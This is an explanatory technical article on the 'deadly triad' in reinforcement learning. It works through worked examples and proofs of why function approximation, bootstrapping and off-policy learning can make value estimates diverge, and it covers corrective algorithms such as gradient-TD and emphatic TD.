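# The deadly triad in value learning, and the instability added by learned visual encoders

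## Value learning and the three ingredients of the deadly triad

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In many of its methods, the agent estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and each available action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The deadly triad is a combination of three techniques that can make these estimates grow without bound instead of approaching the true values. The three techniques are function approximation (one set of shared parameters produces all the estimates), bootstrapping (the agent updates its estimates using other estimates of its own) and off-policy learning (the agent evaluates one way of behaving using data from another). Each is useful by itself, and agents that train neural networks on stored experience commonly use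 all three. Researchers showed theoretically in the 1990s that the combination can make estimates diverge, and since 2022 some have argued that learning from images adds another source of instability.

### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the problem as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step the agent receives the current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and the next state. In one example, a robot arm picks up and places objects. The state might be the latest readings of joint angles and velocities, the actions the motor voltages, and the reward +1 for each object placed correctly, less a small penalty for jerky movement. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single photograph of the arm would not be enough, because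 it shows where the joints are but not how fast they move.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an episode's rewards are 1, 0 and 5. The return from the start is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, and the return from the second state is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The return at any step equals the next reward plus the discounted return after it, so the return from the start is also 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05.

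Discounting also limits the total reward an agent can collect. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) used this limit to detect divergence. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no true value can be larger than 100 in size, so any estimate beyond 100 must be wrong. They call this soft divergence, to distinguish it from estimates that grow to infinity.

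The value function V(s) is the average return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. With Q, the agent can choose an action by comparing a few numbers. Sutton's conference tutorial *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (December 2015) gives an example with two states, A and B, and a discount factor γ = 0.9. In A, action 1 gives a reward of 10 and leaves the agent in A, while action 2 gives a reward of −10 and leads to B four times out of five. Under the best policy, action 2 has the higher Q-value, 133.77 against 130.39, because B offers an action with a reward of 40. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q.

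### Learning a guess from a guess

The agent does not start out with these values. It could play an episode to the end, note the return and average over many episodes, which is the Monte Carlo approach. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and α a small step size. The sum r + γV(s′) is the TD target, and the bracketed expression is the TD error. The agent moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target.

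Suppose that, in the earlier episode with rewards of 1, 0 and 5, the current estimates are 4 for the starting state and 3 for the second. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, the TD error is −0.3, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for the starting state falls to 3.97. The actual return was 5.05, so the update went the wrong way, because the estimate for the second state was too low. With further visits, the second state's estimate climbs towards 4.5, and the starting state's estimate rises in turn. When each state has its own entry in a table and the policy stays fixed, TD learning provably converges to the right values if the step sizes are suitable.

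Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the version for control, that is, for finding a good policy and not just evaluating a given one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, so the target is based on the greedy policy, whichever action the agent takes next. Q-learning converges to the values of the best policy if it stores its values in a table, uses suitable step sizes, and visits every state and action often enough.

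How far a method leans on its own estimates is a matter of degree. An n-step return sums n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

When n = 1, this is the ordinary TD target, and when n reaches the end of the episode, it is the Monte Carlo return.

### Why practitioners want each ingredient

Function approximation is the hardest of the three ingredients to do without. Sutton and Barto point out that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe, so an agent with a camera cannot store a table of values and will almost never see the same state twice. It has to generalise, so a function v(s; w) with weights w replaces the table. The function may be a weighted sum of a few hand-made features or a neural network with millions of weights. Because there are far fewer weights than states, changing one weight alters the values of many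 states at once. This lets experience in one state help in another, but it also means that updating one state can accidentally change the value of the state that supplied the target.

The learning rule has to change as well. Ordinary supervised learning compares a prediction with a fixed correct answer and moves the weights down the slope (the gradient) of the squared error. In TD learning the "correct answer" is r + γv(s′; w), which depends on the same weights. The usual rule ignores this and treats the target as a constant:

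w ← w + α [ r + γv(s′; w) − v(s; w) ] ∇v(s; w)

Here ∇v(s; w) is the vector of derivatives of the prediction with respect to each weight. The full derivative of the squared TD error would replace that last factor with ∇v(s; w) − γ∇v(s′; w). The rule drops the second term, so it accounts for the weights' effect on the estimate but not on the target. Sutton and Barto therefore call it a semi-gradient method. True gradient descent on a fixed error reduces that error if the steps are small enough, but a semi-gradient update can raise the target by more than it raises the estimate, which widens the gap between them.

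Keeping the missing term gives the full gradient, which also pulls the later state's estimate towards the earlier one, even though the later state is closer to the actual rewards. Sutton and Barto report that such methods learn much more slowly in practice, and they give a three-state problem in which the naive version converges to wrong values even when the values are stored in a table. Most practitioners have stayed with the semi-gradient.

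The case for bootstrapping is speed. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive and, 25 minutes later, is stuck in traffic with another 25 to go. A Monte Carlo learner cannot correct the first estimate until it reaches home, while a TD learner moves it towards 50 minutes immediately. Learning at every step also means the agent does not have to store a whole episode and can learn on tasks that never end. In their test on a five-state random walk, averaged over 100 runs, TD learning had consistently lower error than Monte Carlo learning. Nobody had proved a general advantage when they wrote, and they mention an exception that is relevant to learning from images: bootstrapping can hurt when the state representation is poor and generalises badly, as seems to happen in Tetris.

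Off-policy learning separates the policy the agent learns about (the target policy) from the one that produces the data (the behaviour policy). Q-learning is off-policy because it evaluates the greedy policy while the agent also tries other actions to explore. Sutton illustrated the difference with a walk along a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and the agent moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum, so it accounts for the random missteps and learns a safer route further from the edge. Sarsa collects more reward during training, but Q-learning's path is better once the agent stops exploring.

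Off-policy learning appeals to people who train neural networks mainly because it lets them reuse data. An off-policy method can learn from the same step many times, whereas an on-policy method should discard its experience each time the policy changes. Sutton and Barto regard the freedom to explore as a convenience, since Sarsa is often good enough, but consider off-policy learning essential for a more ambitious agent that learns many predictions about many policies from one stream of experience. In both uses, the mix of states in the training data no longer matches the mix that the target policy would visit. According to van Hasselt and colleagues, the agent may then use some values as targets much more often than it updates them, so accidental changes to those values go uncorrected.

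### The statement and the name

Sutton and Barto claim that any method combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training is in danger of instability and divergence, and that a method with only two of the three can avoid this danger. They do not claim that every method with all three will diverge. In his tutorial, Sutton said, "Any two without the third is ok", but he noted a known counterexample for on-policy learning with a non-linear function, which he considered very artificial.

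The instability can appear even when an agent only evaluates a fixed policy, without exploring or searching for a better one. It can occur with a weighted sum of features as well as with a neural network. Dynamic programming, which computes values from a complete description of the environment, can also diverge, so neither randomness nor ignorance of the environment is necessary. It counts as off-policy here because it updates all states equally, however rarely the policy would reach some of them.

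Sutton used the name "the deadly triad" in a tutorial he gave in Montreal on 7 December 2015, though papers commonly credit it to the 2018 textbook, as van Hasselt and colleagues do. His slides have a page with that heading and the same three items, and the textbook's historical notes trace the name to the tutorial. The notes also trace the idea to a workshop paper that Sutton wrote in 1995, and credit the thorough analysis to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in 1997.

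### The parts of an agent that learns from pixels

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Google DeepMind built to play Atari games, shows the basic layout. Its input is a stack of four 84-by-84-pixel screen images, so the network can detect movement as well as position. The encoder consists of three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to turn the pixels into features. Two fully connected layers then turn the features into one Q-value for each joystick action. The part of a network that estimates Q is the critic, and its layers after the encoder are the critic head.

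DQN chooses an action by comparing the estimated values of at most 18 actions. A robot whose motors accept any voltage within a range has infinitely many actions, so it cannot compare them all. Agents for such tasks therefore add an actor, a network that outputs the action directly and learns to produce actions to which the critic assigns high values. The actor and critic often share an encoder, and in many of these agents only the critic's TD loss (the squared TD error) changes the encoder's weights.

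The replay buffer stores past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, and training draws random batches from it. The batches come from a mixture of old policies, which makes learning even more off-policy than Q-learning already is. DQN also bootstraps after a single step, so it has all three ingredients of the triad, yet it learned to play many of the games.

Researchers compare such agents on a few shared test suites:

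- Atari is a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console with a small set of joystick actions; van Hasselt and colleagues used 57 of them.
- Atari 100k is a test of data efficiency on 26 of those games, with only 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play.
- The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies that an agent moves with continuous forces, using either camera images or a low-dimensional state, meaning a short list of true quantities such as joint angles and speeds.
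- Procgen is a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, which makes it possible to train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

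## 1995 to 1997: counterexamples and the on-policy convergence proof

In the mid-1990s, published results on TD learning with function approximation seemed to contradict one another. Peter Dayan had shown in 1992 that the method converges on average when the approximator is linear, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Several researchers, including Leemon Baird and Geoffrey Gordon, then published examples in which close variants of the method diverged. Sutton noticed in 1995 that the failing variants used a separate rule to choose which states to update, instead of following the states that the process visits. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that this difference determines whether convergence is guaranteed for linear approximators. They thank Sutton for prompting their work by pointing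 out that an earlier counterexample of their own disappears once the agent updates the states it visits.

### Two states and one weight

That earlier counterexample comes from a 1996 article, although later papers often cite the 1997 analysis for it. State 1 always leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The approximator multiplies a single weight w by a feature that equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so its estimates are w and 2w. Both are correct when w = 0.

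Suppose the agent updates only state 1. The target is 0 + γ × 2w, the estimate is w, and the derivative of the estimate with respect to w is 1. The semi-gradient rule gives:

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

The change in w is proportional to (2γ − 1)w, so for any γ above ½ each update pushes w further from zero. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its starting size. A smaller step size only delays this growth. With α = 0.01, w takes about 960 updates to grow by the same factor.

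Each update raises the target by nearly twice as much as the estimate, and no update corrects the estimate for state 2. Sutton and Barto explain how off-policy learning allows this in draft textbook pages reproduced in the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*. An on-policy agent that enters state 2 must also leave it, and the update on leaving lowers w unless the next state has an even higher estimate, which would itself need a still higher one to support it. An off-policy agent may leave state 2 by an action that the target policy never takes. Importance sampling weights each update by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's probability. This ratio is zero here, so the update on leaving state 2 does not lower w.

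Two states joined by one transition are only a fragment of a problem, so the full version says what happens next. From state 2 the process returns to state 2 with probability 1 − ε and ends the episode with probability ε. The expected change from updating state 2 is:

α[γ(1 − ε) × 2w − 2w] × 2 = −4α[1 − γ(1 − ε)] w

This always pulls w towards zero, and the outcome depends on how often it happens. If the agent updates both states equally often, the two effects add up to:

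(2γ − 1) − 4[1 − γ(1 − ε)] = γ(6 − 4ε) − 5

The weight diverges when this is positive, which happens when γ > 5/(6 − 4ε). With ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.893, well below the discount factors that most agents use. With ε at 0.25 or more the threshold is at least 1, so equal updating does not make the weight diverge for any discount factor.

On-policy, an episode that starts in state 1 passes through state 1 once and through state 2 an average of 1/ε times. The expected change per episode is then proportional to:

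(2γ − 1) − (4/ε)[1 − γ(1 − ε)] = −1 − 2γ − 4(1 − γ)/ε

Every term is negative, so with small enough steps w shrinks to zero for any γ and ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, an update of state 1 contributes +0.98 and an update of state 2 contributes −0.436. To stay stable, the agent needs at least 2.25 updates of state 2 for each update of state 1. It makes only one if it updates both states equally often, but ten if it updates them at their on-policy frequencies.

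Fitting the targets more thoroughly does not prevent divergence. If the agent computes both targets from the current w in each round and then solves exactly for the least-squares weight, the new weight is γ(6 − 4ε)/5 times the old one, which gives the same threshold. The target network that DQN later used only slows the growth.

The example is fragile. Van Hasselt and colleagues added one learnable number u, so that each estimate became w × (feature + u), and kept updating both states equally often. The estimates rose sharply at first, then fell and settled at zero. One might conclude that divergence results from having too few parameters.

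### Baird's star problem

Baird's star problem, also from 1995, rules out that explanation. The original had six states. Five led to the sixth, and the sixth led to itself. The textbook pages use a seven-state version with two actions. The "solid" action leads to the central state from anywhere, and the "dashed" action leads to one of the six outer states at random. The target policy always takes the solid action. The behaviour policy takes it with probability 1/7, so the policy visits all seven states equally often. All rewards are zero and γ is 0.99.

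The approximator is linear, with the estimate 2wᵢ + w₈ for outer state i and w₇ + 2w₈ for the central state. The seven feature vectors are linearly independent, so the eight weights can represent any set of state values exactly, including the true values, which are all zero. The problem is easy to learn with a lookup table.

The standard demonstration starts with w₇ at 10 and every other weight at 1, so the estimate is 3 for each outer state and 12 for the central state. Each outer state has a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 and a TD error of 8.88. The central state's TD error is only −0.12, because its target is its own discounted estimate. The weight w₈ appears in all seven estimates, so six large errors push it up and one small error pushes it down. One full sweep with α = 0.01, averaged over the seven states, raises each outer estimate by 0.127 and the outer states' target by 0.150. The outer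 states' TD error therefore grows from 8.88 to 8.90, and it keeps growing with further sweeps.

That sweep used exact expected updates, as in dynamic programming. Sutton and Barto report that the weights diverge for any positive step size, and that changing only the update distribution from uniform to on-policy restores convergence.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains the star problem by counting the updates to the shared weight, which every outer state raises and only the centre lowers. The size of the updates also matters. In the seven-state version, the count is six to one at every discount factor, but the average dynamics under uniform updating diverge only when γ is above 15/17, or about 0.88. At γ = 0.99, the weights stop diverging once the centre receives more than about 86% of the updates. On-policy learning gives the centre nearly all of them,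 because the target policy stays there once it arrives.

Baird also gave a variant in which Q-learning diverges for the same reason. This worried researchers because Q-learning otherwise has the best convergence guarantees of any control method. Sutton and Barto write in the draft pages that they knew of no case of Q-learning diverging when the behaviour policy was greedy with a small amount of random exploration, though nobody had proved that it could not.

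### The matrix behind both examples

Both examples are cases of one formula. Let Φ be a table with one row of features per state, so that Φw is the list of all the estimates. Let D be a diagonal matrix whose entries d(s) give the share of updates that each state receives. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy, and let r be the list of expected rewards. Averaged over the data, the linear TD update is:

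w ← w + α(b − Aw), with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr

If the weights settle anywhere, they settle at the w* for which Aw* = b. Each update multiplies the remaining distance, w − w*, by (I − αA). With one weight, A is a single number. If it is positive, the distance shrinks for small enough α, and if it is negative, the distance grows for every α. With many weights, the corresponding condition for convergence is that all the eigenvalues of A have positive real parts. Positive definiteness, meaning xᵀAx > 0 for every non-zero list of weights x, is a stronger property that guarantees this. Rewards appear only in b, so they affect where the weights would settle but not whether they do, which is why examples with zero rewards are enough to demonstrate divergence.

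Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, computed A for the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and state 2 leading to itself forever. When 99% of the data comes from state 1, A is about −0.97 and the weight diverges. The on-policy distribution puts everything on state 2, so A = 2 × (2 − 1.98) = 0.04 and learning is stable but slow. A changes sign when state 1 receives about 4% of the updates, so a small departure from the on-policy distribution is enough to make this example diverge.

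### Why on-policy data keeps A positive

The on-policy distribution d is the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state under the target policy. It is stationary, meaning that if the current state is distributed according to d, so is the next state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof that A is positive definite depends on this property.

Take any non-zero x and let y = Φx be the values it assigns to the states. Write (Py)(s) for the expected value of y one step after state s. Then:

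xᵀAx = Σ d(s)y(s)² − γ Σ d(s)y(s)(Py)(s)

Call the first sum ‖y‖², the average squared value over the updated states. The argument has three steps.

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second sum is at most ‖y‖ × ‖Py‖.
2. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. So ‖Py‖² is at most the average of y² over the states that come next.
3. Because d is stationary, the states that come next have the same distribution as the states the agent updates. That average is therefore ‖y‖² again.

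Together these give xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖y‖², which is positive as long as the features are linearly independent and every state has a positive share. Only the third step needs on-policy data. In the two-state example without an ending, updating both states equally makes the average squared value over the updated states (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, in units of w². The next state is always state 2, so the average over next states, which supply the targets, is 4. The targets are larger than the estimates being corrected, and a discount factor close to 1 does not shrink them enough to offset the difference.

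Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also describe this geometrically. The features usually cannot reproduce the targets r + γPv exactly, so the algorithm moves towards the closest values they can represent, which are the projection of the targets. Computing the targets multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ, provided that the distance weights states by the on-policy distribution. The projection never lengthens a distance that uses the same weights as the projection itself. On-policy, the weights match, so every round brings the estimates closer to a fixed point. Off-policy, the projection uses the data's weights, and it can lengthen on-policy distances by more than the discount factor shortens them. In the two-state example with equal state weights and γ = 0.99, both targets are 1.98w, and projecting them changes the parameter from w to 1.188w.

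The resulting theorem covers one fixed policy and a linear approximator. It assumes that the process has a stationary distribution giving every state a positive probability, that the features are linearly independent, and that the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Under these conditions, TD(λ) converges with probability one for every λ from 0 to 1. TD(λ) blends n-step returns of all lengths, with λ = 0 giving one-step TD and λ = 1 giving the full Monte Carlo return. For processes that never end, the result was new even for values stored in a table.

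The theorem also guarantees that the error of the final estimates is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the error of the best approximation the features allow. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 1 for Monte Carlo learning and 100 for one-step TD. A footnote gives a tighter bound, credited to V. Papavassiliou, which reduces the one-step TD factor to about 7. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the estimates converge to them for any λ.

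Tsitsiklis and Van Roy then proved a converse. For any update frequencies chosen without reference to how the process moves, there is a process and a linear approximator on which one-step TD diverges if the discount factor is high enough. Their construction has zero rewards, a single feature, and a next state whose distribution doesn't depend on the current state. For example, let the next state be state 2 with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.1, with features 2 and 1 as before and γ = 0.99. Updating both states equally often gives A = −0.32. Updating them as often as they occur, 90% and 10% of the time, gives A = +0.13. Because an agent rarely knows the stationary distribution in advance, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy concluded that the only practical way to get data that avoids divergence is to follow the process itself.

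### Removing one ingredient at a time

Without function approximation, Φ is the identity matrix and A becomes D(I − γP). This matrix may not be positive definite, but in each row the diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others by at least (1 − γ)d(s), so every eigenvalue has a positive real part. Tabular learning is therefore stable under any data distribution that keeps updating every state. In the two-state example, the entry for state 2 falls to zero by itself, and the entry for state 1 then does too.

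Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which does not depend on the weights. The term with γP disappears and A becomes ΦᵀDΦ, which is positive definite for any D with positive entries. The data still determine how much each state's error counts, but the weights converge to the best fit under that weighting. In the two-state example, the return from state 1 is zero, so each update multiplies w by 1 − α. With a neural network, the problem becomes ordinary regression on fixed targets, which can still end in a poor solution. Off-policy, however, the agent has to reweight each whole return by a product of probability ratios, one for each step, and long products are very noisy.

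For on-policy learning, the theorem applies only if the policy stays fixed, but a learning agent changes its policy whenever its estimates change. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy said that their analysis does not cover changing policies, and that in some examples the policy never settles. In 2000, Gordon narrowed this gap in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*. He proved that the weights of two on-policy methods, one-step Sarsa and V(0), stay within a bounded region, although they may oscillate forever. V(0) is the method behind the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

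### An on-policy case that diverges

The theorem is also limited to linear approximators, which summaries often omit. Rawat, for instance, writes that the Tsitsiklis–Van Roy guarantee holds when there is no off-policy learning, but doesn't mention linearity at that point. The 1997 paper itself contains a counterexample, the one Sutton considered very artificial, in which bootstrapping with a non-linear approximator diverges on purely on-policy data.

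The counterexample has three states arranged in a ring. At each step the process stays put or moves to the next state with equal probability, so it visits all three equally often. All rewards are zero, so the true values are too. The approximator has one parameter, θ, that determines all three value estimates. The estimates always sum to zero, so they define a point on a plane. As θ increases, this point spirals slowly outward around the origin.

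The TD targets are γ times the expected estimates one step later. On this plane, averaging each state's estimate with its neighbour's halves the distance from the origin and turns the point by 60 degrees. With γ = 0.99, the target is therefore about half as far from the origin as the current estimates and 60 degrees ahead of them. The estimates can move only along the spiral, which widens slowly. Moving forwards turns them towards the target and takes them only slightly further out, so it brings them closer to the target. Each update therefore increases θ, but the new target is again 60 degrees ahead, so θ and the estimates grow without bound.

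Replacing the bootstrapped target with the actual return reverses the direction of the updates. The return is zero in every state, so the target is the origin, and the value estimate can get closer to it only by moving backwards along the spiral.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed the average motion for very small steps and did not give a rigorous proof for the random algorithm. They called the approximator "somewhat contrived" and the example a warning, and did not intend to rule out non-linear approximators in general. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the shorter conference version, notes that the curve is smooth. But the curve reaches the true values only in the limit as θ goes to minus infinity, which is an odd property for an approximator. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open whether the same divergence could happen with a more standard approximator such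 as a neural network.

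## From 1995: algorithms designed to converge off-policy

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof requires data from the policy under evaluation, so it doesn't cover an agent that reuses old experience. Other researchers kept the off-policy data and changed the learning rule so that it provably converges. Some replaced the semi-gradient with true gradient descent on an error that shrinks under any data distribution. Others kept the TD update but weighted it to make the matrix A positive definite again.

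### Baird's residual gradient

Baird proposed the first of these methods in the 1995 paper that introduced the star problem. The Bellman error of a state is its expected TD error, E[δ | s], averaged over the rewards and next states that could follow. Baird's residual-gradient method performs gradient descent on the average square of this quantity:

BE(w) = Σ d(s) (E[δ | s])²

Suppose the agent updates only state 1 of the two-state example. The TD error there is (2γ − 1)w, and descending its square gives:

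w ← [1 − α(2γ − 1)²] w

The factor (2γ − 1) is now squared, so w shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.904, whereas the semi-gradient update multiplied it by 1.098.

Minimizing the squared Bellman error runs into the double-sampling problem. For each state, the gradient of this error is proportional to E[δ | s] × E[∇δ | s], a product of two averages. One observed transition gives a sample of both δ and ∇δ, but both depend on the same next state, so their product is generally a biased estimate of the gradient. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states drawn from the same starting state, one for each factor. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply them, but a real robot usually cannot. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) points out that the problem disappears in deterministic environments, where a second sample would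 be identical to the first.

An agent that uses the same sample twice minimises the average squared TD error instead, which equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the TD error. The variance term pushes the estimates for the possible next states closer together. In Sutton and Barto's three-state problem, state A leads to B or C with equal probability and no reward, B ends the episode with a reward of 1, and C ends it with 0. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. The single-sample method settles at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because B's estimate is a compromise between its own reward and the estimate for A.

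Even with two samples, the residual gradient can learn very slowly. Suppose state 2 always leads to itself and supplies all the data. With γ = 0.99, each ordinary TD update shrinks w by a fraction equal to 0.04 times the step size. For the residual gradient, the fraction is (2 − 1.98)² = 0.0004 times the step size, a hundred times smaller.

A small Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values either. If every estimate is too high by 10 and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.1 in each state, because the error in the target cancels most of the error in the estimate. With a limited dataset, many value functions can also fit the same transitions.

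### Importance sampling and its variance

Off-policy data differ from on-policy data in the actions taken in each state and in how often each state occurs. Multiplying an update by the importance sampling ratio, ρ, corrects only for the actions. The updates still weight states by how often the behaviour policy visits them, so A can have the wrong sign.

In 2001, Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta proposed correcting for the states as well, by multiplying each update by the product of all the ratios since the start of the episode. On average, this restores the target policy's distribution of states, so Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem applies again.

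Multiplying importance-sampling ratios along a trajectory gives the updates high variance. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) uses a version of the two-state example in which the left action leads to state 1 and the right action leads to state 2. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, while the target policy always goes right, so the ratio is 2 for right and 0 for left. After 20 steps, the product of the ratios is about one million in about one run out of a million, and zero in all the others. Its average is exactly 1, as it should be, but almost every run learns nothing from that step and a very rare one makes an enormous update. In a task that never ends, the product can grow without limit. Researchers eventually abandoned this approach in favour of gradient-TD methods.

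### A projected error and a second set of weights

Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei introduced gradient-TD learning in 2008. These methods keep the behaviour policy's state distribution and are designed to find the weights w* to which ordinary TD would converge if it were stable, where Aw* = b. Least-squares TD estimates A and b from data and solves for w* directly, but A has one row and one column per weight, so a million weights would require a trillion entries. Gradient-TD methods need only a second list of weights, and their computation per step grows in proportion to the number of weights.

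Their objective starts from the list of Bellman errors for all states, r + γPΦw − Φw. The features usually cannot represent this list, so the next step is to project it onto what they can represent. The projection matrix is:

Π = ΦC⁻¹ΦᵀD, with C = ΦᵀDΦ

Multiplying the list of Bellman errors by ΦᵀD gives b − Aw, so the projected list is ΦC⁻¹(b − Aw). Its average squared size is the projected Bellman error:

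PBE(w) = (b − Aw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aw)

This is zero exactly when Aw = b. The 2008 method used a simpler objective without C⁻¹, the squared length of b − Aw, as *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) explains. Each step of gradient descent on the projected error multiplies the remaining distance, w − w*, by I − αAᵀC⁻¹A, up to a constant factor in α. The matrix AᵀC⁻¹A is positive definite whenever A is invertible. With one weight it is A²/C, which is positive for any nonzero A.

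The gradient still contains a product of two averages, Aᵀ and C⁻¹(b − Aw). Gradient-TD methods avoid the need for a second sample by learning the second factor gradually, in an extra weight vector z. Its output h(s) is an estimate of the expected TD error in state s. The most widely used version, temporal-difference learning with gradient correction (TDC), updates both sets of weights after each transition, where δ is the TD error:

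w ← w + αρ [ δ∇v(s; w) − γh(s)∇v(s′; w) ]

z ← z + β [ ρδ − h(s) ] ∇h(s)

The first term in the update of w is ordinary TD, and the second corrects for the effect of the weights on the target. A related method, GTD2, also uses h(s) in the first term, in place of δ. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that TDC performed better than GTD2 in earlier comparisons.

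In the left-right version of the two-state example, the correction reverses the direction of learning. All rewards are zero, γ is 0.9 and w starts at 10, so the two estimates are 10 and 20.

1. The TD error is 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 in state 1 and 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 in state 2.
2. Averaged over the two equally common states, the ordinary TD term is ½ × 8 × 1 + ½ × (−2) × 2 = +2. TD alone moves w away from zero.
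3. C is ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5, so z settles at 2/2.5 = 0.8, which makes h 0.8 in state 1 and 1.6 in state 2.
4. Under the target policy the next state is always state 2, whose feature is 2. The correction is −0.9 × (½ × 0.8 × 2 + ½ × 1.6 × 2) = −2.16.
5. The total is −0.16, so w moves towards zero.

With α = 0.1, TD raises w from 10 to 10.2, and TDC lowers it to 9.984. TDC is stable here, but it shrinks w 12.5 times more slowly than TD makes it grow.

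The calculation assumes that z has already settled. If z starts at zero, the first update is ordinary TD and goes the wrong way. With small steps, TDC converges in this example only if the second step size, β, is more than 8% of α. Using two step sizes also complicates the proofs, and earlier proofs for this class of algorithm assumed that successive samples were independent. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It gives the first proof that off-policy TDC with linear features converges with probability one when it uses eligibility traces, which let one TD error update several earlier states.

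An algorithm that converges can still converge to poor value estimates. Suppose state 2 leads to itself forever, γ is 0.99, 4% of the updates go to state 1, and leaving state 1 earns a reward of 1. The true values are 1 and 0. A is −0.0008 and b is 0.04, so w* = −50 and the estimates w and 2w are −50 and −100, even though the projected Bellman error is zero. Minimising the unprojected Bellman error gives estimates of about −1 and −2, which are much closer to the true values. The best possible fit has w at about 0.01. J. Zico Kolter showed in 2011 that the solution minimising the projected error can be arbitrarily far from the true values. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, nonetheless report that the projected error often leads to a better solution than the Bellman error, and judge the overall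 evidence inconclusive.

### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary update and a single weight vector, and changes how much each update counts. If an agent updates state 1 using the estimate for state 2, it should also update state 2 in proportion, so that it corrects the estimates it relies on. Sutton and colleagues do this with one extra number, the followon trace F, which starts at 1:

F ← 1 + γρF

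w ← w + αFρδ∇v(s; w)

The ratio in the first line is from the previous step. F is a discounted sum of how strongly earlier updates depended on the current state's estimate. If the agent took an action that the target policy never takes, the ratio is zero and F restarts at 1.

On average, this weights each state by f(s), the discounted number of visits it would receive if the target policy took over from states that the behaviour policy reaches. In the left-right example, the target policy leaves state 1 immediately, so f(1) is 0.5. It stays in state 2 forever, so f(2) is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5. With w = 10, state 1 still contributes 0.5 × 8 × 1 = +4 to the average update, but state 2 contributes 9.5 × (−2) × 2 = −38. The total changes from +2 to −34, and A from −0.2 to +3.4. The update is larger partly because the weights add up to 10 instead of 1.

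The general proof concerns the matrix F(I − γP), where F now stands for the diagonal matrix of the weights f(s). Its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative, and its row sums are positive. Such a matrix is positive definite if its column sums are also positive, and the weights f make each column sum equal to the share of time that the behaviour policy spends in that state. In the example, the column sums are 0.5 and −0.4 under ordinary off-policy TD, and both are 0.5 with emphasis.

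Products of ratios appear again, but discounting reduces the influence of ratios from early in the episode. In the example, a contribution to F is multiplied by 1.8 each time the agent goes right and drops to zero when it goes left. After t steps, its average has shrunk to 0.9ᵗ, while its variance has grown roughly as 1.62ᵗ. Sutton and colleagues ran the algorithm 50 times with a step size of 0.001. Most runs quickly approached the correct value of zero, but a few jumped far away before returning. Ordinary off-policy TD diverged in all 50 runs.

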